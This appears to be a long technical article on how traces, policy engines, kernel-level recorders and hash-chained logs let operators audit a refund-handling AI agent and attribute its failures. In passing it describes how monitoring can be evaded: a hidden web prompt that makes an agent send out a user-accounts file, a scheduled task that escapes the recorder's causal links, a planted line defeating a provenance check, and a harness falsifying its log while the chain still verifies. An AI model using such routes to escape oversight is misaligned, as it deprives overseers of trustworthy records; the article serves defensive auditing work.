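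Suppose the shop is considering a lower limit of 300 dollars and wants to know how many customers it would affect. In AgentCore, the shop can add a forbid policy in log-only mode. The engine evaluates this policy on real requests and reports the results, but bases its decisions only on the active policies. If a customer then asks for 400 dollars and receives it, the trace shows that a forbid policy matched. Someone who looks only at the match could wrongly conclude that the assistant broke a rule.

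AWS therefore also reports whether a log-only policy would have changed the decision. The new policy would have changed the decision on the 400-dollar refund. It also matches the 640-dollar refund but would change nothing there, because the existing limit already denies it. AgentCore compares each log-only policy separately with the active policies, so if the shop tests two new policies at once, the results may not show what would happen if it activated both.

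The shop can put a single policy or the whole engine in log-only mode. If the engine is in this mode, the gateway enforces nothing, so even an active policy's denial doesn't stop a payment. To interpret a recorded "deny", an investigator needs to know both settings at the time of the request. AWS's sample listing includes a policy with the status "ACTIVE" and the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", and a reader who noticed only the status might assume that the policy was blocking requests.

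Mode changes take a few seconds to take effect, so the time of a change doesn't show which mode applied to a request moments later. Log-only results can also be incomplete, because AWS limits the lists of matches to 1,000 entries per request and warns that evaluation is sometimes partial. This doesn't affect the enforced decision, but it makes a missing log-only match weaker evidence than a recorded one.

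### A written rule and a model's score

AWS's example of a log-only policy forbids a request if a guardrail's confidence that the user's message is violent exceeds 0.7. In Cedar this looks much like the shop's refund limit, since both compare a number with a fixed threshold. Anyone can confirm that a score of 0.82 exceeds 0.7. But unlike the 640 dollars, which a person can find in the tool call, the score came from a model, and the comparison doesn't show which words in the message produced it.

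The difference matters when a customer objects. She can dispute a refund denial by arguing that she asked for 460 dollars, that a manager had approved the refund or that the limit is unfair, and the shop can look into each claim. If a guardrail blocks her message as violent, she can reply that it wasn't, but neither she nor the shop can point to the step that went wrong. The shop could run the guardrail again, but getting the same score would show only that the model was consistent. A recorded category or reason narrows the question, but someone still has to ask why the model chose that category.

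AWS recommends choosing the threshold empirically, by running the policy in log-only mode for days or weeks, comparing its scores with messages that people have labelled, and picking a threshold based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked messages that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the policy blocked. In AWS's example, the threshold changes from 0.7 to 0.65, so the same message with a score of 0.68 would pass before the change and fail after it. A record with both the score and the threshold could explain why the result changed. AWS reports both numbers as metrics, which describe traffic over a period, so the shop would also want them on the span to explain why one customer's message was blocked.

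A written rule can also depend on a model's judgement. In Wang and colleagues' expenses example, the policy check was correct but relied on a model's wrong label for a sightseeing tour. Anyone could repeat the check and get the same approval. A record of the rule and its input explains the verdict only as far as someone can verify the input.

### Which policies can someone check from a trace?

The shop's limit applies to each refund separately, so two refunds of 320 dollars on the same order would both pass, although they total 640. A model might also respond to the denial by proposing 500 dollars, which the limit allows. Kube Agentic Networking notes that agents often change the details of a request when they retry, and recommends linking such attempts through a common trace identifier. An investigator could then see the denied and successful requests together, but to stop the later one,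 the engine would need a rule about earlier requests.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, divide policies into four classes according to what a check has to take into account. Applied to the shop, each class calls for different evidence:

| The policy depends on | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No single refund may exceed 2,000 dollars | The amount |
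| Earlier events | Refunds on an order may not exceed its price in total | The price and every earlier refund on that order |
| Time limits | An approval is valid for 24 hours | The approval and the refund, with their times |
| The meaning of text | A refusal must give the true reason | The reply, the true reason and someone's judgement |

A policy that depends only on the current action is the easiest to check afterwards, provided that the trace or the decision log contains the action's details. The shop's Cedar rule is almost this kind of policy. It depends on whether someone has already approved the refund, but the gateway turns that into a yes or no value on the current request. An investigator can repeat the comparison using that value alone, and needs the list of approvals only to confirm that the value was correct.

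Policy engines can also evaluate earlier events directly. AWS supports a second policy language, Dogwood, whose conditions can depend on what has already happened in a session, such as whether an approval came before a transfer or whether a running total is below a budget. A running total would catch two refunds of 320 dollars in one session, but not if the customer got the second refund in a new session the next day.

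To find out whether existing recordings contain enough history for such checks, Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of recorded attacks that lead agents into harmful tool calls. AgentDojo also includes harmless runs. No agent or model ran during the test. A program called MonPoly compared the recordings with five formal rules, one of which concerned destructive actions:

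□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the log", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". The rule requires that every destructive action *a* come after an approval of *a*. The other four rules required the same for payments, sending data outside, switching off protections and changing device settings.

The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful AgentDojo attacks on agents using GPT-4o, but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs (36 of 123). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the recordings, which contain no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. A list of risky words would have produced the same verdicts. They consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions. If a shop left approvals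 out of its traces, honest and improper refunds would likewise look the same.

An entry that looks like an approval may not be enough either. One STAC recording contains a search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The monitor counts the confirmation as an approval and raises no alarm, although every recording in STAC is an attack. The call's name doesn't show that a person agreed to the deletion. The shop would do better to record who approved a refund, for which order, for how much and when.

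Rules about where a value came from have a related weakness. Suppose the shop may pay refunds only to the card used for the order. A naive check might accept any card number that appears earlier in the trace, and a customer could pass it by typing a different number into the chat. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, a single planted line defeated a naive check of a value's origin on 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. This attack stopped working when the check tied each value to the lookup that produced it. For the shop, that would mean accepting a card number only from the order record.

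Time limits should be easier to check in the shop's traces than in these collections, which never record times. But an approval given the next morning is in a separate trace, so checking the 24-hour limit requires both traces and the link between them.

Kekatos and colleagues place the meaning of text outside formal checks of this kind, and that includes the false sentence about the return window. Software could do part of the check by comparing the delivery date with the length of the window. But someone must first recognize that the reply claims the window has closed, and an assistant can phrase that claim in many ways. A person can do this for one complaint. To check thousands of replies, the shop would probably use another model, whose verdicts would also need explaining.

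## What can be missing from a trace, and can the record be trusted?

A policy check can use only the steps that the trace contains. Suppose the refund customer complains a week later, and the shop finds no trace of her request, or finds one with no policy span. The missing step may never have happened, it may have happened without leaving a span, or someone may have deleted the record. The gap looks the same in each case, so an investigator needs to know how gaps arise and which other records could show what happened.

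### Requests that sampling drops

OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default, according to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide from a company that sells tracing software. So the shop loses traces to sampling only if someone there chose to drop them.

Suppose the shop uses head sampling to keep 1 percent of requests, and its assistant sends harmful replies to five customers in one day. The sampler decides before anyone knows how a request will end, so it drops each of the five traces with a probability of 0.99. The chance that it drops all five is:

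0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

On about 95 percent of such days, the shop would have no trace of any harmful reply. It would take 69 harmful replies for the shop to have an even chance of keeping a trace of at least one, and 299 for a 95 percent chance.

OpenTelemetry points out that a sample of 1 percent or less can represent a busy system very accurately. Such a sample can show common patterns, but if someone needs the records of five particular requests, it probably won't contain them.

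Tail sampling can do better because it uses the finished trace, but it helps most with problems that somebody anticipated. A rule that keeps every trace with a denied payment would keep the refund trace, but a rule that keeps every trace with an error would drop it, because none of its spans has an error status. Neither rule would keep the trace of a reply that gave a customer the wrong delivery date, because nothing in that trace marks it as unusual.

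Tail sampling also requires the sampler to store the spans of every unfinished request, which can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, according to OpenTelemetry. If the sampler can't keep up, it may fall back on a simpler method, so the shop could lose traces of denials during its busiest hours. Some large systems use head sampling first to reduce the load. If the shop did this at 1 percent, its rule for denials would apply to only 1 percent of them.

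OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second, and avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling calls to language models and agents at all. A refund assistant that receives one request a second can reasonably keep every trace. A busier shop could send the traces left out of its sample to cheaper storage, where a search may be slow but can still find one customer's request.

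### Steps that leave no span, or only part of one

Even when every trace is kept, the records of a single request may not be linked if the trace's identifier gets lost. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which several agents work together on questions about a company's computer systems. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls, but each writes its own log, so an engineer who wants to follow one request has to join the logs. Passing the trace's identifier along with the messages between agents would remove this work. Tool calls can have the same problem. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that the agent and the tool server may both produce records that aren't linked to each other, as happened to Red Hat's developers.

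Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging methods cover individual model and tool calls well but record the links between agents less consistently. An investigator can try to match unlinked records by time and order number, but the match may be wrong if the same customer sends two requests about one order within a minute.

Other steps leave no span because nobody instrumented the code or finished setting up tracing. NVIDIA's guardrail library, for example, silently discards every span from its IORails engine if the developer hasn't configured a TracerProvider, the component that supplies working tracing code. Sometimes a company doesn't know that a program is calling a model. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis software, compared its own telemetry with its AI providers' bills and found that nearly half of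 its early AI spending was unaccounted for. The figure comes from a post promoting a product that addresses the problem, but the method is sound because the bills come from outside the company's tracing system and can reveal calls that the system missed.

Instrumented software can also leave out something important. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. One harness, SWE-agent, a research program for fixing software faults, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the rejected reply nor its own rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. If the shop's software worked this way, the model could propose two refunds at once and the trace would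 contain only its second attempt, with a single refund. Most harnesses did better. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

A trace can also include a step but cut off part of its content. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that captures at most about 128 kilobytes of text at a time and flags incomplete messages. Without the flag, a reader could mistake a shortened prompt for a short one. Token counts can be missing too. When a model's reply arrives in pieces, NVIDIA's IORails records token counts only if the provider sends them, and otherwise omits the attribute. A report that counts the missing values as zero will understate the shop's usage.

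Some gaps occur on the provider's side, where the caller's software can't observe them. Siddharth and colleagues ran an agent on a Llama 3.3 model hosted by IBM's watsonx service. Before a model processes a conversation, a chat template combines the separate messages into one text. On this service, the template left out tool results whenever the conversation included system instructions, so the model kept requesting the same tool until the agent reached its limit on repeated steps. The fault had not appeared in an earlier deployment of the agent behind a different gateway. The developers fixed it by moving the instructions, word for word, into the first user message.

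If the provider's template dropped a tool result, a trace written by the caller would still contain it, because the caller did send it. The shop's captured prompt includes the policy engine's "deny", but this does not prove that the model received it. If the template had dropped that result, the model would have written its reply without the denial in its input.

### Recording in the application, at a gateway or in the operating system

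Wang, Sun and colleagues found that most logging methods record from within the agent's own code, which has the best information about what each step was for. Others record from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. Each location leaves different gaps:

| Where the recorder runs | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the application | Each step and its place in the request, including retrieval and internal checks | Programs without instrumentation, and anything the application's code fails to write down |
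| At a gateway | Model and tool calls that pass through, whichever program sent them | Calls that take another route, and steps inside the application |
| In the operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections and, with suitable probes, the text of model calls | What an action was for, and what happens on other machines |

To use Snowflake's gateway, developers only have to change the address to which their programs send model calls. The gateway counts the tokens and records policy outcomes itself, so the figures don't depend on each program's reporting. Like AgentCore's gateway, it covers only the calls that go through it, although Snowflake advertises that "No client opts out". In one set of experiments, Dai and colleagues closed off every other route by running each agent in a restricted network whose only exit was a logging proxy, a gateway that copied all the traffic.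 No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

### AgentSight

The best-known example of recording agents from the operating system is AgentSight, which Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built with eBPF. This Linux feature runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, after checking that they are safe. AgentSight uses it to collect two streams of data:

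- Probes on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic copy each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption.
- Probes in the kernel record when the agent, or any program it started, opens a file, runs another program or connects to a network.

Neither stream requires changes to the agent's code. To connect them, AgentSight tracks the programs that the agent started and any that those programs started in turn, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matches details such as file names between the reply and the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything that looks suspicious.

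In the first of three tests of AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions linked to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to send a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the whole sequence from the web page to the transfer. The second model rated the sequence as a likely attack. An application trace might have contained only a successful tool call named "execute script".

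In the second case, a research agent repeated a failing web search with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight's second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project and sometimes had to wait because they needed the same files. These cases show that the recorder can capture activity across several programs, but they don't measure how many attacks it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

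AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4 percent, an average of 2.9 percent, with each task run three times. Bao and colleagues repeated the measurement on another machine, with their own versions of the tasks and five runs of each, and found slowdowns of 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent, which also average 2.9 percent. The slowdown therefore seems small, though the figures for single tasks are less reliable because the model's response times vary.

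Zheng and colleagues claim that their signals "definitively establish" which reply caused which action. This is too strong, since two events can be close in time and mention the same file without one causing the other. Bao and colleagues also describe an attack that AgentSight can't connect to its source. An agent creates a scheduled task and exits, and an hour later the operating system's scheduler runs the task, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight can't make the connection because the agent didn't start the scheduler and the delay is far longer than half a second.

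Bao and colleagues built their own recorder, AgentLoupe, which attaches a label to each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens or runs the file. It traced this attack and one other back to the model calls behind them, and slowed the three tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent. They have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or miss a link.

In the shop's case, this kind of recorder could show whether the assistant's software contacted the payment service after the denial, even if the developers had never instrumented that connection. If the payment service ran on another machine, the recorder would not capture what happened there.

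### Spans written during the request and after it

Spans can also differ in when the software creates them. NVIDIA's IORails engine creates each span while the step is running. NVIDIA's older engine, LLMRails, keeps an interaction log during the request and builds the spans from it afterwards. The finished traces look much alike, but a span built from the log can contain only logged information that the conversion code carried over.

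If the program crashes halfway through a request, IORails may already have sent the spans for the completed steps, while LLMRails has not yet built any. If someone alters the interaction log before LLMRails converts it into spans, the spans will contain the alteration. A mistake in the conversion code can put the same error into every trace. An investigator who has rebuilt spans should therefore ask for the original log as well.

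*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guidance favours records made at the time of the event over records reconstructed once the work is finished. However, live records can also be wrong. Microsoft's sample guardrail writes its span live, but a crash can leave a false "allow".

### Making later changes detectable

Suppose the shop's trace does contain the denial, but the customer suspects that someone edited it after she complained. She can't check this with ordinary telemetry, but she can with a tamper-evident log, which engineers usually build in three steps.

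The first step is append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. This prevents accidental changes and stops most users from editing the log, but it doesn't stop an administrator who can switch the restriction off. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, anyone who relies on such a log still has to trust the organization that runs it.

The second step is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing agents' actions, computes the hash of each entry from its content, its position in the log and the hash of the entry before it:

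hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

H is the hash function. Three entries from the refund case might look like this, with invented hashes far shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model proposes 640 dollars | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The policy engine denies the refund | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | The assistant replies | a94b | 30f2 |

If someone changes "denies" to "allows" in entry 2, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the entry no longer matches its hash, a94b. If the editor replaces that hash too, the new hash won't match the value stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every later hash.

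Someone with full control of the log can do that, and shortening the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the shop deleted entry 3, the first two entries would still verify, and the log would look shorter.

The third step is therefore to give someone outside the shop a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. If an auditor holds the hash 30f2 and the number 3, the shop can't rewrite or shorten those entries without producing a mismatch. The auditor doesn't need to see the customer's messages, because the hash doesn't contain their text.

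In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions to test what each layer adds. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no successor to reveal the change. They also tested forks, in which someone keeps two versions of the log that share a beginning and shows a different one to each reader. The chain alone detected none of the ten forks because both versions are valid chains. Comparing the versions with hashes published earlier exposed all ten.

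Bindschaedler and colleagues' system groups events into batches of 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole batch. It combines this hash with the previous batch's value and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. They estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network. An attacker who takes over the computer can still rewrite events logged since the last publication, up to 100 seconds of the log at one event per second. Smaller batches shorten this period but cost more.

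A chain can still let the shop delete personal data. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a fingerprint of the text rather than the text itself, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases the text.

### An unaltered record can still be false

If the chain and the outside copy match, the entries they cover have not changed since the auditor received the hash. But the entries may have been incomplete or untrue when the software wrote them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

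Dai and colleagues showed that a record can pass a hash-chain check and still be false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also used a language model to examine the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework only partial credit.

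Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, one model identified 49 percent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Another identified 85 percent but wrongly suspected 42 percent of the originals. A majority vote of human readers identified 37 percent of the altered copies.

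A second record, written by different software, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then compared this log with the harness's record, treating anything missing from the harness's record as a possible omission and anything found only there as a possible invention. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, where it reported only tool calls that SWE-agent had left out.

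The outside log can also contain false information. In 14 further runs, the harness changed any failed software test result before passing it to the model, so the log of model traffic recorded the false result. Eleven of those runs had a failed result to change, and in all 11 the log of programs revealed the change because it had recorded the test's own failure code. The operator could also rewrite the outside log. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log.

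Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain why an agent's own log is never enough to show that it always followed a rule. Suppose the shop claims that its assistant paid no refund above 500 dollars without approval in September, and the assistant's log contains no such payment. The log would look the same if the assistant had paid a 700-dollar refund without approval and its software had failed to record it. A method that reads only this log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't safely confirm the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the log would pass verification in both cases.

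Disproving the claim takes less evidence. One authenticated payment of 700 dollars by the assistant is enough, provided the list of approvals is complete and contains none for that payment. If the shop has lost part of the list, the payment may still have been approved, so the missing approval doesn't disprove the claim.

The shop can therefore ask its payment company for a list of September's refunds and match each one to a trace and, if the refund needed one, an approval. An unmatched payment needs investigation before anyone blames the assistant. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, its entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the account. The shop would face the same uncertainty if its staff and its assistant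 paid refunds from one account. It could avoid this by giving the assistant its own account.

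## Can a trace show which step went wrong?

Suppose the shop has confirmed that its trace of the 640-dollar refund is complete and includes the text of the model calls. The reply contains a false sentence about the return window, and any of six steps might explain it. An investigator can work backwards from the reply, checking whether each step's input already contained the error.

### Working back from the false sentence

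The output guardrail ran last, but the false sentence was already in the text it checked, which came from the second model call. That call's prompt included the passage about the 30-day return window and the word "deny" with no reason attached. It contained no statement that the window had closed, so that false claim first appears in the call's output.

The investigator still has to check the steps that supplied the prompt. The policy engine correctly denied the payment. The retrieved passage describes the shop's return policy accurately. The first model call's output included a proposed payment above the assistant's limit, but no claim about return windows.

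Working backwards this way finds the point where a false statement enters, but it can miss an omission. The policy engine logged the reason for the denial but didn't return it to the assistant. Since nothing in the prompt is false, an investigator who looks only for false statements will stop at the second model call. To notice the missing reason, she has to ask what information the model needed to write a correct reply and which step should have supplied it.

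Automated investigators also tend to stop too early. *DataTrace* (2026) tests AI agents on tracing a data fault back through the steps that produced the data. GPT-5 found the cause in 88 percent of cases when it was one step away from the symptom and in 67 percent when it was three steps away. The accuracy of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 38 to 6 percent. Most of its wrong answers were on the path between the symptom and the cause, and on average it stopped about one step short.

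### Why call order does not establish cause

All six steps in the refund trace have the root span as their parent. These links show that the steps belonged to the same turn, but not that the denial went into the second prompt. If the developers had nested the policy check under the first model call, its parent link would be different, but the customer would have received the same reply. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) notes that the structure of a trace depends on the instrumentation as well as the agent.

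The order of the steps doesn't show which one went wrong either. Four steps finished before the second model call began, including an input guardrail that probably had nothing to do with the false sentence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a log of agents' outputs gives only their order, not the input each agent had when it acted. Recording the prompts adds that information, but in the refund case the prompt contains both the passage and the bare "deny", so both remain possible causes.

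A step caused the outcome if changing that step would have changed the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, build their definition of a "decisive error" on this idea. They imagine correcting one mistake, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later steps follow from the correction. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake is decisive when:

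Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. If adding the reason to the denial would have led to a correct reply, the decisive error would be the policy engine's uninformative response, one step before the false sentence appeared. If leaving out the passage about returns would also have worked, and fetching it counts as a mistake, the decisive error would instead be the retrieval step because it ran first, though the shop might still do better to fix the denial.

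Chen and colleagues label the point where failure became inevitable, taking each step's job into account. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it, Chen and colleagues hold the second agent responsible; under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it would be the first. The shop's output guardrail checks only for abuse and card numbers, so it isn't responsible under either definition. If the guardrail also had to check facts, Chen and colleagues' label for the same trace could change.

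Some failures may not be caused by any single step. Wang, Pei and colleagues observe that when several agents divide up a task badly, there is often no single faulty agent. A test that requires naming one responsible step therefore measures both skill at finding causes and agreement with a labelling rule. The shop would have to rerun the request to learn whether a particular correction would have changed the reply.

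### Early tests against human labels

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions that often required web research. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in each log. Although the definition involves a corrected run, the experts chose the labels by judging what a correction would have done. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels before they discussed them.

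GPT-4o then tried to match the labels. It identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases when it read each log as a whole. Its best result for the exact step was 14.2 percent, when it read one step at a time. Choosing a step at random would have scored about 12 percent, averaged the same way. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the exact step was close to zero.

The verdicts were more useful in bulk. Across the logs of one system, every reading method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure. A shop with a thousand complaints might learn which part of its assistant to repair first, even if it couldn't rely on the verdict for any one customer.

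*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on traces in OpenTelemetry's format, so its test is closer to the shop's situation. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents doing research or repairing software. A model had to name both the span and the type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18 percent on the research traces and 5 percent on the repair traces. Length was one obstacle, since the research traces averaged nearly 290,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not take in the full repair traces.

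### Results in 2026

The best scores on both tests have risen considerably, on Who&When with newer models and on TRAIL with a different way of reading the traces:

| Test | High score in 2025 | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs: exact step | 26% (GPT-4o) | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Who&When, long logs: exact step | 14% (OpenAI o1) | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| TRAIL, research: flagged spans that contain a marked error | 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 82% (GPT-5.4, one span at a time) |
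| TRAIL, software repair: same measure | 24% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 86% (GPT-5.4, one span at a time) |

The newer Who&When figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long logs, so they can be compared only roughly with the 2025 figures, and Opus 4.8's lead over the next model on the long logs amounts to one log.

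Zheng, Wu and colleagues also asked whether weak models fail to detect the mistake or detect it and still give the wrong answer. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier picked the right step in 48 percent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14 percent. This suggests the log contained more usable evidence than the model's answers reflected. But the classifier learned from labelled logs in the same dataset, so it may partly have learned where in a log mistakes usually occur.

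More complete records help too. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and recorded what each agent received as well as what it produced. An AI tool that could search these traces found the step that went wrong in 30 percent of cases, but in only 17 percent without the inputs and the description of the system. The shop's default traces contain no text, so such a tool would have even less information.

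In one of the three systems, accuracy was 8 percent for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52 percent for those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails because of it. Their annotators also found steps hard to label. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The high TRAIL scores come from Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks and were testing the company's own product. The product uses GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately, then combines the results. When the same model read whole traces, it scored 29 percent for research and 7 percent for repair, so dividing up the trace made a large difference. However, the measure counts only the spans that a tool flags, so a tool that flagged one obvious error per trace and missed the rest could score 100 percent. Flagging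 spans at random would score about 29 percent overall, because the annotators had marked errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

A model's score at finding the faulty step is therefore worth comparing with simple guesses. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces and asked for one faulty step. The model never chose the labelled step. Always choosing the middle of the trace was right in 10 percent of the research traces and 3 percent of the repair traces. GPT-4o is now an old model, but readers would still need to know how well guessing does to judge a newer model's better score.

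An answer that is a few steps off can be good enough for a person who is going to read the trace anyway. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a tool whose answer was within five steps of the labelled one in 73 percent of cases. This would save a lot of reading in a run of a hundred steps, but none in the refund trace, which has only six steps below the root.

Real traces may also be harder to diagnose than those in the tests. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) kept 1,000 of 1,890 runs that contained errors. The excluded runs included those with missing records or errors that nobody could verify. Who&When contains only failed runs, so every trace in it has a mistake to find, whereas an investigator often doesn't know whether there is one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) includes 538 correct runs among its 1,423 to test whether a model can recognize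 when nothing went wrong.

### Planting a known fault

Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement over labels by causing the failure themselves. They take a run that works, change one step and run it again, so they already know where the fault is.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that injects faults and records them in an OpenTelemetry trace. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool call time out, or replace a model's response with a malformed one. The affected span keeps its type but gains attributes for the kind of fault and the rule that triggered it. An engineer can then compare the normal and faulty traces side by side. Anyone who uses these traces to test an automated investigator has to remove the added attributes first, because they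 identify the fault it is supposed to find.

Seyedghorban and colleagues describe two other systems, AEGIS and AgenTracer, that plant errors to produce labelled examples. Planting errors is much quicker than labelling by hand. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions a collection of 12,326 runs with planted errors, compared with the 184 logs in Who&When.

Even when researchers know what the fault is, though, they can't be sure of its effect, because the agents may recover from it or the run may fail for another reason. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so researchers have to repeat both the normal and the faulty version. Seyedghorban and colleagues ran 30 tasks five times under each condition and planted a one-second delay at one model call. In a simple two-agent system, the delay lengthened the run by 1.05 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents write software together,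 the average increase was 48 seconds but the median was 14, so a few runs account for much of the increase. A short delay does not itself change what the agents write to one another, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference. The experiment measured only delays and did not test whether anyone could find the fault from the trace.

The shop could plant a fault that resembles its own problem. It would take requests in which the denial included the reason and the assistant repeated it correctly, and reduce the denial to a bare "deny". If false reasons became much more common, the shop would know that the missing reason contributed to them. It would also have a set of traces for testing any tool meant to locate failures.

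Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. A dropped message leaves an obvious gap, but when a model misreads a return policy, the error appears in a fluent sentence. A tool should therefore pass tests on both kinds of fault. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests its tool, Sauron, on both. Sauron searches a trace over several sessions. On TRAIL's research traces, it was 18 percentage points more accurate at locating errors than the best competing tool when all used GPT-5.6 Sol, at two to three times the cost.

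### Failures that are easy and hard to locate

Failures are easiest to locate when the software reports them, as with a timeout, a rejected password or a missing field in a payment request. The span then has an error status and usually a message. Chen and colleagues found that, in one system, their tool identified the responsible agent in 53 percent of failures by data-processing agents but only 22 percent of failures by web-research agents. They suggest that a crashed script leaves clearer evidence than an ambiguous search result. Failures reported by software were rare in TRAIL, however, where badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42 percent of the errors.

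A trace can also show that a document is missing or a tool is wrong, but only to someone who knows what should have been there. If the shop records the list of retrieved documents, an employee who knows the refund rules can see that the page about the 500-dollar limit is absent. Each tool's name is on its span, but the name doesn't show whether another tool would have been better. Most of the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested scored between 0 and 0.08 out of 1 at recognizing wrong-tool errors from the evidence in traces, although OpenAI's o3 reached 0.53.

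Some problems are visible only in a single span and others only across the whole run. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Judging each span separately and judging the run as a whole both exposed the invented figures. Only the first method caught a badly formed tool call, and only the second caught the poor search and the repeated failed attempts.

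A misreading inside one model call is the hardest error to trace. In the refund case, the investigator can find the false sentence in the second model call, but the trace has no smaller steps inside that call. If the prompt had not included the delivery date, she might not have noticed that the sentence was false.

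## What do stored prompts expose, and how can they be protected?

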